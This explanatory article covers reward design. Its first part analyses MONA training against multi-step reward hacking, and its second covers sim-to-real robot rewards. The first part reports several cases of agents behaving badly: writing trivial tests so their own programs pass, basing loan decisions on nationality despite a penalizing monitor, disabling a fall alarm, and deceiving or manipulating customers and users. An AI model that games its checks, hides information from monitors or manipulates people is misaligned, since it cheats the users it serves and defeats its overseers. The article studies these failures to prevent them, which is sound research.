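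Which event counts as the outcome also matters. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains agents on what customers bought and finds that the agents' recommendations improve. But customers still decide what to buy based on foresight. The sale of the $1,021 4K television would have counted as a success, because the customer was disappointed only after buying it.

Even accurate hindsight can reward the wrong behaviour in longer tasks. MONA argues that an agent rewarded for good results can learn to produce them through a series of steps its overseer would not have approved.

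## Does rewarding only foreseen consequences prevent multi-step reward hacking?

Suppose the wet-floor robot can unplug an alarm that registers its falls. With the alarm unplugged, a fall scores 0 instead of −20, so crossing is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, more than the detour's 6. Neither step is worthwhile without the other, because unplugging the alarm earns nothing by itself and crossing with the alarm on is worth only 1 point.

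*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*. The agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward without preparation. Examples are the robot whose long arm triggers the door sensor from the near side and a chatbot that flatters its user.

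Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones. An early step can disable the checks on a later one, and a series of unusual steps can take the agent into situations that nobody has thought about. Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward, which doesn't work if nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that removes the incentive for multi-step hacks even when nobody can recognize one.

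### Reward for one step at a time

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state sₜ learns to choose the action aₜ that maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

where E is the expected value. A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + r_A(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r_A is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Training optimizes only the immediate reward, as if γ were 0, but the agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan because the approval reflects their expected later benefit. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model.

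Standard algorithms need only a small change. The agent acts through whole episodes as usual, but the researchers then cut each recording into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and train on the result.

When the robot reaches to unplug the alarm, its overseer has to judge whether doing so will help the robot get to the far door. The overseer sees no reason why it would, so unplugging the alarm scores no better than leaving it alone. The overseer doesn't need to suspect that the robot could later hide a fall.

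The idea goes back to the *approval-directed agents* that Paul Christiano described in 2014. These agents take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. TAMER also maximized each rating without adding up future ones, but it wasn't designed to prevent reward hacking. In a later essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that the simplest plausible strategies for aligning AI involve training a model on how much people expect to like the consequences of its actions. He lists the difficulty of evaluating consequences as the first problem.

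MONA has the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards. It can therefore still gain by making a bad action look promising.

### Tests that are too easy

In an invented example, a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes.

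| | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training maximizes the total reward, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA favours the thorough tests because their first-step reward is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the trivial ones. At the second step, the MONA agent writes the best program it can, which passes half the tests.

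Ordinary training would favour the thorough tests only if the judge scored them more than 0.5 points above the trivial ones. With MONA, any higher score is enough. But if the judge gave the trivial tests 0.95, MONA, like ordinary training, would favour the trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The agent wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then a solution. A fixed copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. (The prompt told the agent that it was a bad programmer, because Gemini was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.)

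After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was clearly cheating. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The reward included a penalty for long programs, which probably encouraged cheating, since returning a list takes fewer characters than sorting it.

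Both agents trained on the same scores, including the judge's score for the tests. Scoring each step is therefore not enough to prevent a multi-step hack if the program's score can also reward the choice of tests. However, the judge did not score coverage, so MONA did not reward the agent for writing varied tests. The agent probably wrote them because the model already tended to.

In a simulated loan task, ordinary training produced an agent whose decisions depended on applicants' nationality, even though a monitor penalized any mention of it. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality.

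These two environments have only two steps each, and the researchers designed them so that hacking would earn more reward. Another experiment, reported in an appendix, suggests that an incentive to hack doesn't always lead to hacking. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by agreeing on who would win each one at a low price. With ordinary training, they tried colluding but settled on competitive bidding. They also settled on competitive bidding with MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training setup.

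### How far ahead should the agent look?

A toy environment called Camera Dropbox allows longer plans. An agent on a small grid gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the agent loses at most 0.5 points for steps, which is less than the 1 point it gets for the second box.

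The researchers computed the approval with the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. They then varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps of reward that training takes into account. At a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often.

Few real overseers know the value of every position, so the researchers also added random noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. But a one-step agent hacked less with no approval than with very noisy approval, presumably because random errors in the approval sometimes rewarded part of the hack.

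Training with MONA also made an agent that always blocked the camera unlearn the habit. This suggests that MONA can remove learned hacks as well as keep agents from discovering them.

A designer could allow a somewhat longer horizon to improve performance. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe when the hack required more boxes. But outside a toy environment, the designer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

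The size of a step matters for the same reason. If writing the tests and the program counted as a single step, MONA would favour the trivial tests, which would score 1.8 against 1.4. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

Even with small steps, the agent can set up a hack by accident. Suppose the robot unplugs the alarm to free a socket for its charger, and the overseer approves. If crossing the floor counts as one step and is rewarded according to the recorded result, crossing now earns 7 points within that step, compared with 6 for the detour.

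Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that a model trained myopically might learn to plan ahead anyway. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. A model that acquired goals elsewhere in its training could still pursue a multi-step hack.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer's forecasts may be poor, and approval can instead be calculated from results. When Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan task, the reward hacking returned. After the agent's first step, a frozen model completed the episode, and the result became the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later self, because the frozen model made the decision, but it could still learn first steps that led the frozen model to a high-scoring decision.

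Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. Approval is safest when the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. The overseer can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. They expect this second approach to often be the right choice, since people can judge many plans that they couldn't carry out.

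Better forecasters can improve the overseer's predictions without exposing hacks. In a prediction market, for example, a trader who notices a hack will predict a high reward without pointing out that the designer wouldn't want it. Simulated outcomes offer even less protection. An overseer who watches the real outcome and calculates the approval from it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

On this scale, RLHS is close to a form of approval in which the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, because the simulated customer decides what to buy and the world model simulates the result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent can nudge such an overseer into completing a hack. In the earlier example, the world model rated a television with no listed resolution too highly, and the assistant learned to talk customers into buying it.

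### Foresight or hindsight?

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see the consequences of an assistant's actions, since the assistant can mislead them before those consequences occur, while Farquhar and colleagues want to keep consequences out of the evaluation so that an agent isn't rewarded for manipulating the outcomes.

MONA doesn't prevent the false claim about 8K resolution. If the customer is the overseer and believes it, the false claim gets more approval than the honest answer, as it does with foresight feedback in RLHF. Farquhar and colleagues classify such deception as single-step reward hacking and would deal with it separately, for example by giving overseers better tools.

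Hindsight feedback doesn't prevent a robot from unplugging the alarm that registers its falls, because evaluators who rely on the alarm then have no record of them. With simulated hindsight, unplugging the alarm raises the robot's score if the simulator includes the alarm and evaluators see only registered falls. Unplugging it has no effect on the score if the simulator leaves the alarm out, so the less realistic simulator is safer in this case.

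RLHS and MONA each block one way for an agent to influence its own evaluation. RLHS keeps the assistant's claims out of the simulated outcome, so the assistant can't raise its score just by raising the evaluator's expectations. With MONA, an agent can't raise the score of an earlier step by changing what happens later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, identify another weakness of hindsight, because an AI system can change what the evaluator wants. For example, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but once the videos have changed his mind, he rates each one at 100. His later preferences give even the first video a rating of 100, so a recommender that maximizes his final judgement shows it. Similarly, a shop's chatbot could persuade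 a customer that 8K resolution isn't worth having. The customer's high rating afterwards isn't evidence that this was good advice, though it may have been.

Short horizons don't solve this problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe a news feed in which clickbait gets the most engagement immediately but loses the user's trust later. A recommender that optimizes only the next step always picks clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. With MONA, avoiding clickbait would depend on the overseer foreseeing the loss of trust and giving clickbait lower approval.

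### Greedy training can still optimize for the long term

A compromise would be to let overseers improve their forecasts by learning from past outcomes, but Carroll and colleagues explain why this is risky.

A typical recommender predicts a long-term metric, such as how long a user will keep watching in the current session, and shows the item with the highest prediction. Engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on what happened after its own recommendations. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining and deployment converge to the same policy that ordinary reinforcement learning would find for that metric, even though each choice looks myopic. Each retraining estimates the long-term value of the current policy's actions, and the next policy chooses the action with the highest estimate.

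The same thing could happen to the coding agent if a predictor estimated the total score that follows each set of tests:

1. At first, the agent's programs pass half the tests of either kind. Thorough tests lead to a total of 1.4 and trivial tests to 1.3, so the agent usually writes thorough ones.
2. The agent occasionally still writes trivial tests, and it learns to write programs that pass all of them. The total for trivial tests rises to 1.8.
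3. The engineers retrain the predictor on the new results. It now predicts a higher total for trivial tests, so the agent writes those.

The agent carried out the hack without ever planning it. At each step, it chose the option with the highest predicted total, and retraining gradually brought the later steps into that prediction.

Real recommenders may not achieve this. Carroll and colleagues note that long-term effects are hard to estimate, that users and content change, and that platforms often filter or rearrange recommendations before showing them.

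But a MONA overseer could go through a similar loop. An overseer who reviews finished projects might notice that those with simple tests usually end with perfect scores. If the overseer starts approving simple tests for that reason, the approval depends on outcomes again, and the hack can return over several rounds of training. An overseer who finds out why the scores are perfect would give simple tests less approval. So past outcomes can improve an overseer's foresight, but only if the overseer understands what caused them.

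### Strategies no overseer would approve

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if no overseer sees its point. In AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move baffled top players, who at first took it for a blunder. An expert overseer would probably have given it little approval. That would have discouraged a good move without preventing any reward hacking, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling move could be either brilliant or a hack, and overseers can't always find out which.

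A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value function of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it chooses the best next step on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. With perfect approval, the agent would be optimal, for the same reason as an agent that maximizes q\*.

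Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for calling a lift and gains 5 points for riding it instead of taking the stairs. The expert always takes the stairs. If the lift is already there, the robot rides it and does better than the expert. If it isn't, the robot doesn't call it, because if the expert then takes the stairs, the call just loses a point. An overseer who expected the robot to ride the lift would approve the call, but the overseer would have to think of the plan.

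Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring for the systems of 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them. They see MONA mainly as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't understand, or as an option for special cases in which even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

Much of the 2026 work on agents for long tasks tries to get more information from outcomes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls step-level supervision and credit assignment the field's central technical problem. *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states and rewards each turn for the change in progress. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, it reports the highest completion rate among the methods it compared at all three model sizes it tested.

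MONA rules out such step scores because they depend on the observed results of the agent's actions. An agent that can change what the checks measure can earn credit without making progress. But approval can be exploited too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to shape a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, and MONA adds an approval reward at every step.

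*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returns to the gridworld and replaces the calculated approval with learned approval. It treats the range between pure foresight and ordinary reinforcement learning as an open problem, because MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. A gridworld can show where this happens for one known hack, but not how much outcome information would be safe for a language model whose possible hacks nobody has listed.

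## Why does a reward tuned in simulation fail on a physical robot, and how do engineers compensate?

Walking robots usually learn in a physics simulator, where thousands of copies can train at once and fall without breaking. Engineers then move the trained policy to the physical robot, which runs it without the reward function. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ECO* with BRUCE, a humanoid robot that is 70 centimetres tall and weighs 4.8 kilograms. The policy is a neural network that receives the commanded speed and the latest 15 sets of sensor readings, and outputs target positions for the leg joints 100 times a second. A low-level controller converts these targets into motor torques 1,000 times a second.

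What transfers to the robot is therefore the behaviour that the reward selected. A reward can describe the task correctly and still select behaviour that works only in the simulator. (Some robots do use a reward after deployment, for instance if they plan at decision time or keep learning on hardware.)

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers tend to develop rewards on whatever simulator is available instead of measuring the real world, so the rewards miss situations that arise only there. Behaviour learned in simulation can fail on the robot because the reward leaves out real-world drawbacks, is highest where the simulated physics is wrong, or uses quantities the robot can't measure, or because the simulator's test for success is wrong.

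### A speed limit hidden in a weight

In an invented example, a designer wants a robot to run fast and gives it v points per second for running at v metres per second. The simulated robot never falls, however fast it runs. To keep the speed reasonable, the designer subtracts a penalty with weight k:

reward = v − k · v²

The reward is highest at a speed of 1/(2k), where its slope, 1 − 2kv, is 0. The table shows what happens to two physical robots, one that falls above 2.5 metres per second and one that falls above 4.

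| k | Best speed in simulation | Robot that falls above 2.5 m/s | Robot that falls above 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 m/s | Falls | Falls |
| 0.125 | 4 m/s | Falls | Runs at its limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 m/s | Runs at its limit | Runs too slowly |
| 0.25 | 2 m/s | Runs with a small margin | Runs at half its top speed |

An engineer who tries k = 0.1 on the slower robot will see it fall and may settle on k = 0.25, but the same reward holds back the faster robot. The right weight depends on each robot's limits even when the task is the same, so a reward copied to a new robot is still tuned to the old one's limits. The value of k also has to be judged against the points for speed, because doubling those points without changing k doubles the best speed.

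The penalty makes up for physics missing from the simulator, so engineers can fix the problem by changing either the reward or the simulator. If the simulator reproduced the falls, they could drop the penalty and each robot would learn its own limit.

### Costs that the simulated robot doesn't pay

Stomping does no damage in simulation, but on a physical robot it heats the motors and wears out the gears. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists wear and temperature among the effects that simulators often leave out. Simulators also rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under a heavy load. This reduces the torque the motors can deliver, so a robot may be weakest just when it tries to accelerate hard.

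Engineers usually add *regularization terms* to the reward to penalize effort, jerkiness or strain. In these terms, τ is a joint's torque, q̇ its speed, a its target position and F the force on a foot. The engineer chooses each weight w, and each sum runs over the joints or feet.

| Term | Formula | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | −w Σ τ² | Motor heating |
| Mechanical power | −w Σ abs(τ · q̇) | Energy use |
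| Action rate | −w Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Sudden changes in the target |
| Action acceleration | −w Σ (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)² | Rapid shaking |
| Impact | −w Σ max(0, F − F_max) | Hard footfalls |

The penalty terms overlap but aren't interchangeable. When a motor holds a bent knee still, the current heats the motor, but the power term is 0 because the joint isn't moving. The torque term does penalize this. For BRUCE's impact term, F_max is 50 newtons, just above the robot's weight of about 47 newtons, so the robot can stand on one foot without a penalty but is penalized for stamping.

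The two action terms penalize shaking far more than ordinary movement. A target that moves steadily by 0.02 radians per step adds 0.0004 to the first sum and nothing to the second. If the target instead jumps back and forth between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, each jump adds 0.04 to the first sum and 0.16 to the second, 500 times as much in total.

Even so, the penalty for BRUCE is tiny. With the weight of 0.002 that Huang and colleagues use, shaking all ten leg joints like this would subtract about 0.004 points per step, while walking at the commanded speed earns up to 1.2. The penalty therefore has little effect except to favor one gait over another when both perform the task almost equally well.

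A large energy penalty creates a different problem because it can easily outweigh part of the task. The reward for speed is 1.2 · exp(−10e²), where e is the error in metres per second. If the command is 0.1 metres per second, a robot that stands still gets about 1.09 points, only 0.11 less than a robot that walks perfectly. With a penalty of 0.1 points per watt, saving two watts gains 0.2 points, which is more than the robot loses by standing still, although other terms still reward stepping.

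Huang and colleagues tried nine energy weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and none gave a satisfactory balance. Low weights did not reduce energy use, while high ones caused instability and frequent falls.

Penalties can also make falling score higher than walking. If a robot's net reward is −0.1 points per step even when it walks well, walking forever gives a discounted total of −10 at γ = 0.99. Falling immediately scores higher if a fall subtracts 5 points and ends the episode. Many rewards include a bonus for every step the robot stays up, which helps prevent this.

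When an episode ends, *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the discounted value the agent expected from continuing, then subtracts 5 points if the robot fell. This always makes falling 5 points worse than continuing, even when the expected return is negative.

### Limits instead of penalties

In the running example, an engineer who knows that a robot falls above 2.5 metres per second could simply specify that limit. *Constrained reinforcement learning* makes this possible by maximizing the reward subject to a limit on some cost. If J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and b the limit, the method used in ECO maximizes

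J_R − λ(J_C − b)

where λ works like a penalty weight, except that the algorithm adjusts it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C − b))

The step size β sets how quickly λ changes. If the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and the cost counts for more. If the policy stays below the limit, λ falls. (Huang and colleagues print a minus sign before β, but their description of λ rising after a violation requires a plus.)

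To limit the running robot to 2.5 metres per second, the engineer can use v² as the cost and 6.25 as its limit. The best speed for a given λ is 1/(2λ), so λ settles at 0.2, the table's weight for that speed. For a robot limited to 4 metres per second, λ settles at 0.125. The engineer no longer has to guess the weight, but still has to know how fast the robot can run.

ECO limits the motors' energy use and the asymmetry between left and right steps. Huang and colleagues compared it on the physical BRUCE robot with PPO, which used an energy penalty, and with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans the robot's motion using a simplified physical model. The table gives averages over 10 runs of 10 seconds each.

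| Method | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.124 | 9.12 |
| PPO with energy penalty | 0.126 | 3.91 |
| ECO | 0.122 | 1.75 |

ECO used less than half the power of PPO and about a fifth of the power of MPC. The researchers' figure of "approximately 6 times" less than MPC comes from a graph of single runs. They also selected runs with similar speeds from a larger set, which makes the power figures easier to compare but the sample less representative.

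The comparison with PPO is more informative for reward design than the one with MPC, which is a different kind of controller. Both policies trained on the same reward terms with the same weights, except for energy and symmetry, so the difference in power comes mainly from how the researchers handled those two terms.

The ECO policy used less power than the PPO policy both in simulation and on hardware, but the difference was smaller in simulation. At a target speed of 0.1 metres per second, PPO used 1.3 to 1.4 times as much power as ECO in three simulators, compared with 2.2 times on hardware.

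ECO's policy walked with straighter knees, lower knee torque and less bouncing. The reward had no term for straight knees, but the power limit was enough to favour them.

ECO still required tuning. Huang and colleagues tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules per 24-second episode, and chose 60 as the lowest that let the robot learn stable walking in the time allowed. That limit is for walking at 0.1 metres per second. At 0.2 they allowed 80 joules, and they suggest relaxing the limit for stairs, because the robot has to lift its feet higher. A limit in joules is easier to interpret than a penalty weight but, like a weight, it applies to a particular robot and task.

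When the number of constraints increased to five, the simulated robot fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms tested met the limit on collisions between its body parts. The researchers suspect that joint angles and body motion give the network too little information to predict such collisions. They also suggest that a two-legged robot has fewer stable ways to move than a four-legged one, so combining several constraints may leave it very few.

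### Twenty terms or fewer than ten

Rewards for walking robots often have many terms, each with its own weight. Zhao and colleagues use 15 terms for walking on a Unitree G1 humanoid, 22 when the G1 also has to control its height, and 20 for walking on a Booster T1. Trying every combination of three values for each of 20 weights would take about 3.5 billion training runs, so engineers adjust a few weights at a time and rely on experience for the rest.

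Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, add a term only if it proves necessary, and end up with fewer than ten for the same two robots. Their reward covers:

- matching the commanded speed and turning rate
- lifting the feet to a suitable height
- staying near a default posture
- keeping the feet parallel and uncrossed
- staying up
- keeping the torso upright
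- changing actions smoothly

Most of these terms still regularize the motion or help the robot learn to walk, so even a minimal reward includes much more than matching a target speed. The penalties start small and grow as the simulated robots learn to stay upright longer, because large penalties early in training could discourage walking before a robot has learned how.

Training takes 15 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with the 10 hours that Zhao and colleagues report for their walking tasks on a different card. An engineer tuning the reward can therefore train with a new weight, try the result on the robot and start again within the hour.

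Seo and colleagues deployed walking policies on both physical robots. They also trained a G1 to follow recorded human motion, using a similarly simple reward from the earlier system BeyondMimic. The robot completed a dance lasting more than two minutes. These demonstrations don't establish how often the policies fail.

Seo and colleagues used a reward with fewer terms, but their experiments don't show that removing terms improves transfer. They also used faster learning algorithms, mirrored training data and strong variation in the simulated physics. Their experiments test the algorithms' settings but don't compare the short reward with a long one under the same physics. A robot that trains on rough ground and gets pushed every few seconds may learn a stable gait without a separate reward term for every part of it. If so, the same short reward could fail in a less demanding simulator.

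### When the best score depends on bad physics

The risk of model exploitation is greater when a robot is rewarded for doing as much of something as possible. A robot that only has to walk slowly can stay within the range where its simulated motors are realistic. Training a robot to throw a ball as far as it can pushes it toward the most extreme motion the simulator permits, which may be outside that range.

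Nolan Fey and colleagues at MIT encountered this problem in 2025 when they trained a legged robot with an arm to throw, lift and drag. Rewards based only on the result encouraged reward hacking. Their solution included learning a model of the motors from recordings of the physical robot, without torque sensors. Making the simulated motors more realistic reduced the reward the policy could earn from impossible motions.

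Another remedy is *domain randomization*, in which the simulator varies its physical parameters during training. For the robot BRUCE, Huang and colleagues varied floor friction from 0.1 to 2.0, motor strength by plus or minus 10 percent, and the delay before each action from 0 to 10 milliseconds. They also added or removed up to half a kilogram, about a tenth of the robot's weight. A policy that exploits one exact friction value will do badly on most of the other floors.

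Suppose the designer of the running robot drops the speed penalty and instead gives each simulated copy its own falling speed, chosen evenly between 2 and 4 metres per second. A copy that falls earns nothing. The policy can't tell the copies apart, so at a speed v in this range its average reward is v(4 − v)/2. This is highest at the bottom of the range, so the policy runs at 2 metres per second. If the copies fall at speeds between 3 and 4, it runs at 3.

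The wider range works for a robot that falls above 2.5 metres per second, but it makes a robot that can run at 4 metres per second needlessly slow. With the narrower range, the first robot falls. Randomization therefore replaces one guess about the robot with another, but the new guess is a range of falling speeds, which has a physical meaning and which engineers can narrow by measuring the robot.

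A policy could avoid this trade-off if it had a way to identify which copy it was controlling. Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, trains a network to infer the physical conditions from the robot's recent motion and passes the result to the policy. If that worked perfectly in the running example, each copy would run at its own limit, for an average of 3 metres per second instead of 2.

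Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, write that heavy randomization makes policies too cautious and has fallen out of practice, and that teams now put more effort into measuring their robots accurately. The point about caution fits the running example, but the claim that heavy randomization has fallen out of practice seems too strong, since the ECO, AGILE and 15-minute systems all use randomization. Seo and colleagues added more of it than BeyondMimic did because they found it made the physical robot's behaviour more stable.

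Randomization also can't correct an error that every simulated copy shares. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, point out that randomization typically varies only fixed parameters, such as mass and friction. If a real motor loses strength as it turns faster, simulated motors that are each uniformly weaker or stronger won't behave like it.

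### Teaching the simulator about the motors

Dao and Fern correct the simulator with data from the robot. In their setup, as on BRUCE, the policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a controller calculates the torque. They add a correction Δτ:

τ = K_p(target − q) − K_d · q̇ + Δτ

K_p sets how strongly the controller pulls the joint towards its target, and K_d sets how strongly it damps the motion. A small neural network for each joint calculates Δτ from the joint's three most recent positions and speeds, so the correction can vary with the joint's motion, unlike a fixed friction parameter.

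To fit these networks, Dao and Fern measure how far the simulation is from reality by comparing how often each joint takes each position in the simulated and physical robots, ignoring the order. Comparing the two robots moment by moment doesn't work well, because a slightly different first step soon leads to a completely different position. It also requires cameras or other equipment to track the body.

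For example, if a joint's recorded angles are 10, 20 and 30 degrees in simulation and 35, 12 and 22 on the robot, the researchers sort both lists and compare them in pairs. The differences are 2, 2 and 5 degrees, which average 3. A slow swing and a fast one can pass through the same angles, so the researchers also compare joint speeds and the policy's actions in this way.

The procedure then has four steps:

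1. Train a policy in the original simulator and run it on the robot.
2. Adjust the correction networks until the simulated data resembles the robot's data.
3. Train the policy further in the corrected simulator.
4. Repeat if a large difference remains.

The method changes the simulator's physics but not the task's reward. With less than five minutes of data from a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, it substantially reduced how far the robot drifted off course, even when the robot walked on two legs.

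Like other learned models, the correction networks are accurate mainly for the kind of motion in their data, so a very different gait may require new recordings.

Greater realism can also make learning harder, and Morgenstein and colleagues explain why this affects large humanoids in particular. A policy first explores by choosing random joint targets. On a small robot, this produces stuttering that soon turns into quick steps. A robot that is c times as large in every dimension has c³ times the mass, and its controller's proportional gain, K_p, has to grow by about c⁴ to hold its body up, while the maximum motor torque grows by only about c³. A robot twice the size therefore has half as much torque relative to K_p, and random targets quickly push its motors to their limits.

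Researchers working on Apptronik's Apollo humanoid first trained a policy in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first one's motion in an accurate simulator, and put the second policy on the robot. They report that it worked without further training on hardware, but give no performance figures. Because the second policy's training used an imitation reward instead of the original task reward, as well as more accurate physics, the case study can't show how much each change contributed.

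### Making the motors behave like the simulator

Engineers can also leave the simulator as it is and change the robot. In simulation, a joint often behaves like an ideal spring with a damper:

I · q̈ = K_p(target − q) − D · q̇

Here I is the joint's inertia, q̈ its acceleration and D the damping. A real motor with a high gear ratio also has friction, play between the gears and delays. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, add a controller to each motor to make it follow the ideal equation. The controller has three parts:

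- The *feedforward* part uses a simple model of the motor to calculate the torque that would produce the ideal motion.
- The *feedback* part measures the remaining error and corrects it.
- The *disturbance observer* compares the commanded torque with the motion that results, estimates the effect of friction and outside forces, and cancels it.

The researchers tested this on a seven-joint arm that traced a figure eight. The table gives the average distance between the hand's position on the physical robot and in simulation, over five trials.

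| Controller | Distance from simulated position |
|---|---|
| Factory setting | 37 mm |
| Simple controller, tuned by hand | 4.7 mm |
| Feedforward and feedback | 2.6 mm |
| Feedforward, feedback and disturbance observer | 1.3 mm |

The full method reduced the error by 96.5 percent compared with the factory setting, but hand tuning alone achieved most of that reduction. Compared with the hand-tuned controller, the full method reduced the error by 72 percent, which is a fairer measure of what it adds. All four controllers ran the same policy, so neither the reward nor the training can explain the differences in error.

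Yamamori and colleagues also tried ASAP, a method that learns corrections from the robot's own recordings. It didn't do much better than the factory setting on the arm. The corrected actions became large enough to destabilize training in simulation. Another team might have tuned ASAP more successfully.

To train a humanoid to walk, one group of researchers used BeyondMimic's training system with its original reward terms, replacing only the motor model and the low-level controller. The robot walked forward steadily, which shows that an existing reward can work on new hardware if the motors behave as the simulator expects. It doesn't show how much the new controller helped, because the researchers give no walking figures for any other controller, and domain randomization during training may also have helped.

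The method can't make a motor stronger or faster. If a policy relies on more torque than the hardware can deliver, engineers still need to set a realistic torque limit in the simulator or penalize high torque in the reward.

Poor settings in a low-level controller can cause problems that look like a faulty reward. Huang and colleagues found that the robot BRUCE became unstable when its feet touched the ground because a stiff ankle controller reacted to sensor noise. They reduced the ankle's K_p and K_d gains, which made the robot more stable on uneven ground. An engineer who saw only the shaking might have increased the penalty for jerky actions and made the robot slower without fixing the ankle.

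### Rewards for things the robot can't sense

A simulator has exact values for everything in it, so a reward can use quantities that the robot's sensors don't provide. The reward for BRUCE uses the robot's true speed over the ground and the force on each foot, but the policy receives neither. This is one advantage of training in simulation, and it does no direct harm because the robot doesn't have to calculate the reward.

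A reward causes problems when it depends on something the policy can't detect. Suppose a robot is rewarded for its true speed but can sense only its joints. If its feet slip, its legs may move just as they do on a dry floor while its body hardly advances. The policy can't respond to the lost speed, even though the simulator reduces the reward for it.

BRUCE tracked its commanded speed less accurately on hardware than in simulation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the sim-to-real gap in general, but the lack of a direct speed measurement may have contributed.

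Engineers commonly compensate by giving the missing information only to the *critic*, the network that estimates the value function during training. BRUCE's critic receives the true speed, the floor's friction and the strength of any push, so it can evaluate the policy's actions more accurately. The engineers discard the critic before deployment. The policy has to rely on its sensor readings, but it receives 15 sets of them, which can contain information about speed or slipping that a single set would not.

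Engineers can also train a teacher policy with full information, then train a student policy to imitate it using only the robot's sensors. The student can copy the teacher's reactions if its sensor readings contain enough clues. If wet and dry floors produce identical readings, imitation cannot teach the student to choose a different action for each.

Engineers also make the simulated sensors less accurate. Huang and colleagues added random noise and constant errors of the size they had measured on the hardware. They also removed the robot's compass direction from the policy's input, because the physical robot's estimate of it drifts, and a policy that relied on an exact direction in simulation would gradually turn the wrong way.

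Hidden quantities also make it harder to check whether a reward worked. BRUCE has no precise force sensors under its feet, so the researchers used knee torque as an indirect measure of whether the physical robot stepped more lightly. Like other proxies, knee torque is safer for comparing gaits than for training, because a robot trained to lower it could shift the load to its hip.

Controllers that plan with the reward at decision time are more vulnerable to this problem, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, because they must compute the reward on the physical robot. If the simulated reward uses exact collision data, engineers have to estimate collisions from sensors, and errors in those estimates immediately affect the robot's choice of action.

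### When the simulator misjudges success

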